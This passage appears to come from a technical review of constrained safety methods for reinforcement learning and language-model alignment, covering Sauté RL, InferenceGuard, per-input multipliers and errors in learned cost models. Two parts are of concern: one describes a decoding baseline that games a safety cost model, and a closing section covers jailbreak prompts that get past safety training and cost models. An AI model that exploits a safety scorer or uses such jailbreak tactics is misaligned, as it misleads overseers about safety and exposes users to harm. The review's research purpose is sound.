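In the goal task, the two ordinary Lagrangian methods met the budget on average, but at least a tenth of their episodes had a cost of 52 or more. Sauté RL avoided this with only a slightly lower task score, 2.77 compared with 2.96 for the plain Lagrangian method.

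The comparison does not show that Lagrangian training failed. In the goal task, even the unconstrained policy had an average cost below 20, so the average constraint required no change to the policy. The figures also come from training runs, and the Lagrangian methods had not converged on Reacher. When Sootla and colleagues evaluated saved policies separately, a few Sauté RL episodes in the goal task exceeded the budget.

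### The same budget during decoding

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply the idea to text generation without changing the language model's weights. Their method, InferenceGuard, works as follows:

1. It samples many possible continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. It updates each continuation's remaining budget using a cost model that can score partial responses. A small additional network can predict whether the finished response will stay within the budget and how helpful it will be.
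3. It gives a large penalty to continuations that have spent the budget or that the network expects to do so, keeps the best quarter, and extends those.
4. If every continuation fails, it samples again while avoiding the tokens it has already tried. After a fixed number of attempts, it continues with what it has.

The table shows results for Alpaca-7B, where "safe" means a total cost of at most 10.

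| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% |
| Best of 500 responses, λ = 5 | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52.2% |
| Search over 256 continuations, λ = 5 | 6.69 | −1.28 | 52.4% |
| InferenceGuard with the additional network | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% |

The two methods with a multiplier had lower average costs than InferenceGuard but produced about five times as many unsafe responses. With Beaver-7B-v3, which had already received safety training, all of InferenceGuard's responses were within the budget.

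"Almost surely safe" is defined by a budget of 10 on one learned cost model, which Ji and colleagues used both to guide the search and to evaluate it. The theorem also assumes an exactly optimal policy and the existence of a policy that never exceeds the budget. A search over a limited number of samples doesn't provide an exactly optimal policy, which is why 9 percent of the Alpaca responses could still be unsafe. Returning a fixed refusal when every attempt fails would prevent this wherever the cost model rates the refusal as safe.

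The theorem's assumption of non-negative costs is also doubtful here, because the average costs in the table are negative. Unless the budget calculation sets negative scores to zero, compensation can also occur within a single response, with safe passages offsetting harmful ones.

### One multiplier for every input

A designer can also limit the average cost of the responses to each prompt. This is stricter than one average over all prompts but less strict than a limit on every response. The multiplier then becomes a function λ(x) of the prompt x, and the Lagrangian is

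R(π) − E[λ(x)(C(π, x) − d)],

where C(π, x) is the expected cost of the policy's responses to x.

Suppose action A has a cost of 1 on every prompt, with a reward of 2 on half of the prompts and 1 on the rest. Action B has zero cost and zero reward, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. If the limit applies to the average over all prompts, the best policy always picks A where its reward is 2 and B elsewhere, for an average reward of 1. If the limit applies to each prompt separately, the best policy picks A half the time on every prompt, and the average reward falls by 0.25 to 0.75. The optimal multiplier is then 2 on the prompts where A's reward is 2, and 1 on the others.

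For an unrestricted language model, the duality gap remains zero if, for every prompt, some policy satisfies the constraint with slack. The state always includes the prompt, so responses to different prompts never share a state, and the problem splits into a separate constrained problem for each prompt. The zero-gap theorem and the bound on the multiplier apply to each of these problems separately. A prompt that allows very little slack may therefore need a very large multiplier.

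Robots lack this advantage. A robot can reach the same crossroads from different starting points, and meeting the limit from each may require a different mix of turns there. A policy that depends only on the current position can't use a different mix for each starting point, much as one policy could not provide the right mix under two sets of dynamics. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the occupation-measure argument is hard to extend to constraints on every state. Its convergence theorem assumes that the return is concave in the policy and that the cost from every state is convex in it. The earlier machine example violates the concavity assumption.

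The paper's method, ALaM, uses a neural network to predict a multiplier for each state. Earlier methods trained such networks by adjusting their weights directly in response to violations. This can spread a high multiplier from a dangerous state to safe ones nearby, or erase it when the policy stops visiting the danger. ALaM first calculates what the new multiplier should be at each sampled state,

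max(λ(x) + ρF(x), 0),

where F(x) is the expected discounted number of violations from state x and ρ is a penalty weight. It then trains the network to predict these targets. A quadratic penalty on F(x) also discourages violations before the multipliers have caught up.

In eight simulated robot tasks, ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost, and replacing the calculated targets with direct weight updates made training less stable. The theorem assumes that the networks can represent the policy and multipliers exactly and that each policy update finds the optimum. The experiments relaxed the limit on F from 0 to 0.1 because the strict version made policies too conservative. With a discount factor of 0.99, a single violation that is certain to happen meets the relaxed limit only if it is at least about 230 steps away. The tests included no language models.

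### Rare inputs and large multipliers

A constraint on every input is also harder to learn from a sample. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for supervised learning. One example in the paper minimizes (θ − 1)² while keeping θ at or below x for every x between 0 and 1. Only the smallest x matters, so the solution is θ = 0, with an objective value of 1.

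With a finite sample, the solution is the smallest x in the sample. If x is uniformly distributed, a sample of 1,000 gives an error of about 0.002 in the optimal value. The error is much larger if small values are extremely rare. If the probability of a value below x shrinks like e^(−1/x), the error is about 0.27 with a sample of 1,000 and still about 0.14 with a sample of a million.

The difficulty comes from the size of the multiplier. Boero and colleagues show that λ(x) is the sensitivity of the optimum to the constraint at x, divided by how likely x is to appear in the data. If no multiplier exceeds γ, the sampled dual value is within 2ζ₀ + γζ of the true one, where ζ₀ and ζ are the sampling errors for the objective and the constraint. In the example, the optimum depends entirely on a single point with zero probability, so no such γ exists.

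One remedy is to cap the multipliers at γ. Boero and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to allowing violations with a penalty of γ per unit. This is an uncomfortable compromise for safety, because it allows violations on the inputs where the constraint matters most relative to how often those inputs occur.

For networks, the duality gap is at most

Mν E[λ(x)] + Mν₀,

where M again limits how fast a loss can change with the prediction, and λ is optimal for a slightly stricter problem. The bound assumes convex losses, a strongly convex objective and the existence of these multipliers. The network must match any blend of its own functions to within ν₀ on average and to within ν on almost every input. Chamon and colleagues' similar bound for average constraints needs only the average error to be small.

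Even then, the guarantee for new data is weaker than the original requirement because it allows violations on a small fraction of inputs, though that fraction shrinks as the sample grows. The dual method also has the familiar recovery problem, since the theorem covers only some minimizer of the Lagrangian, which may not be the one the method finds.

Boero and colleagues tested the approach on a network that predicts whether a team of AI agents will solve a programming task. The training data contained far fewer tasks from the HumanEval benchmark than from the MBPP benchmark. Compared with ordinary training, training with capped multipliers and a limit on every example improved accuracy on HumanEval by 10 percent and reduced it on MBPP by 0.7 percent. As the theory predicts, the rarer HumanEval examples received larger multipliers.

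### When the cost model is wrong

Stricter constraints make the cost model's accuracy more important. Random scoring errors largely cancel in an average over thousands of prompts, but not when every response has its own limit. Such a limit allows every harmful response that the cost model rates as safe and excludes every safe response that it rates as harmful.

Training can also make a rare harmful response common. Suppose the reference model gives such a response with probability 1 in 10,000, and the cost model wrongly rates it as safe as the alternatives. If the response's reward is 1 point higher than theirs and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives it about 69 percent of the time. Solving the constrained problem more exactly doesn't help, because the response is a good choice according to the scores.

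Responses can score well on safety and still be poor answers, as one of Ji and colleagues' baselines shows. This baseline chose each token using the cost model and the language model's own probabilities, without a helpfulness reward. With Beaver-7B-v3, 98.4 percent of its responses were safe according to the cost model, but their average reward was 0.01, compared with 5.83 for the unmodified model. Ji and colleagues attribute such low rewards to very short answers. The examples in the paper are also barely coherent. With Alpaca, a reply to a question about cyberattacks begins "There has yet, to date, been nobody who has demonstrated any knowledge". This suggests that this way of choosing tokens exploited the cost model, although the resulting text was useless rather than dangerous.

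Cost models also make mistakes on ordinary responses. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, reviewers checked 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model. The paper's own cost model rated 786 of them as safe, and the reviewers agreed on 714. Safe RLHF's cost model rated only 94 as safe, and the reviewers agreed on 86, so it rejected at least 628 responses that the reviewers considered harmless. In one of the paper's examples, it rated a refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous and unethical".

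These numbers are hard to reconcile with those of Peng and colleagues, who used a cost model from the same project and found that 91 percent of Safe RLHF responses were safe. The same limit of zero can evidently go with very different levels of safety, probably because the two tests differed in their prompts, model versions or thresholds.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* attributes the problem to the way Safe RLHF's cost model learns from comparisons. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so training the model to rank the responses may push a safe one's score above zero. But the rankings and the safety labels don't have to conflict, since scores of −10, −20, −30, −40 and −50 rank five safe responses and keep them all below zero. Something else must therefore contribute, such as inconsistent labels, a restricted range of scores or incomplete training.

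### New prompts and adversarial users

Even with a perfect cost model, a guarantee from training applies only to a particular set or distribution of prompts. Peng and colleagues define safety over the prompts in their dataset, and the theorem of Boero and colleagues covers new inputs only if they come from the same distribution as the training data. Such guarantees may not cover prompts from adversarial users, who deliberately choose unusual ones.

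If 1 in 100,000 ordinary prompts leads to a harmful answer, a guarantee that allows failures on 0.1 percent of prompts is still met. But an attacker who finds one of those prompts can send it repeatedly and get a harmful answer every time, while the guarantee remains true for ordinary users.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* includes a test on 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safety training and were not in the training data. The paper's cost model rated 106 of its policy's responses as safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF, but that cost model had also guided the policy's training. When people compared the two policies on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, they found the paper's policy more harmless in 677 cases and Safe RLHF in 455. The advantage was much smaller in the human comparison, though the two results aren't directly comparable because the mix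 of prompts was different.

InferenceGuard checks responses during deployment, which at least applies the limit to every new prompt. An attacker then needs a prompt whose harmful response also gets a low score from the cost model. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.
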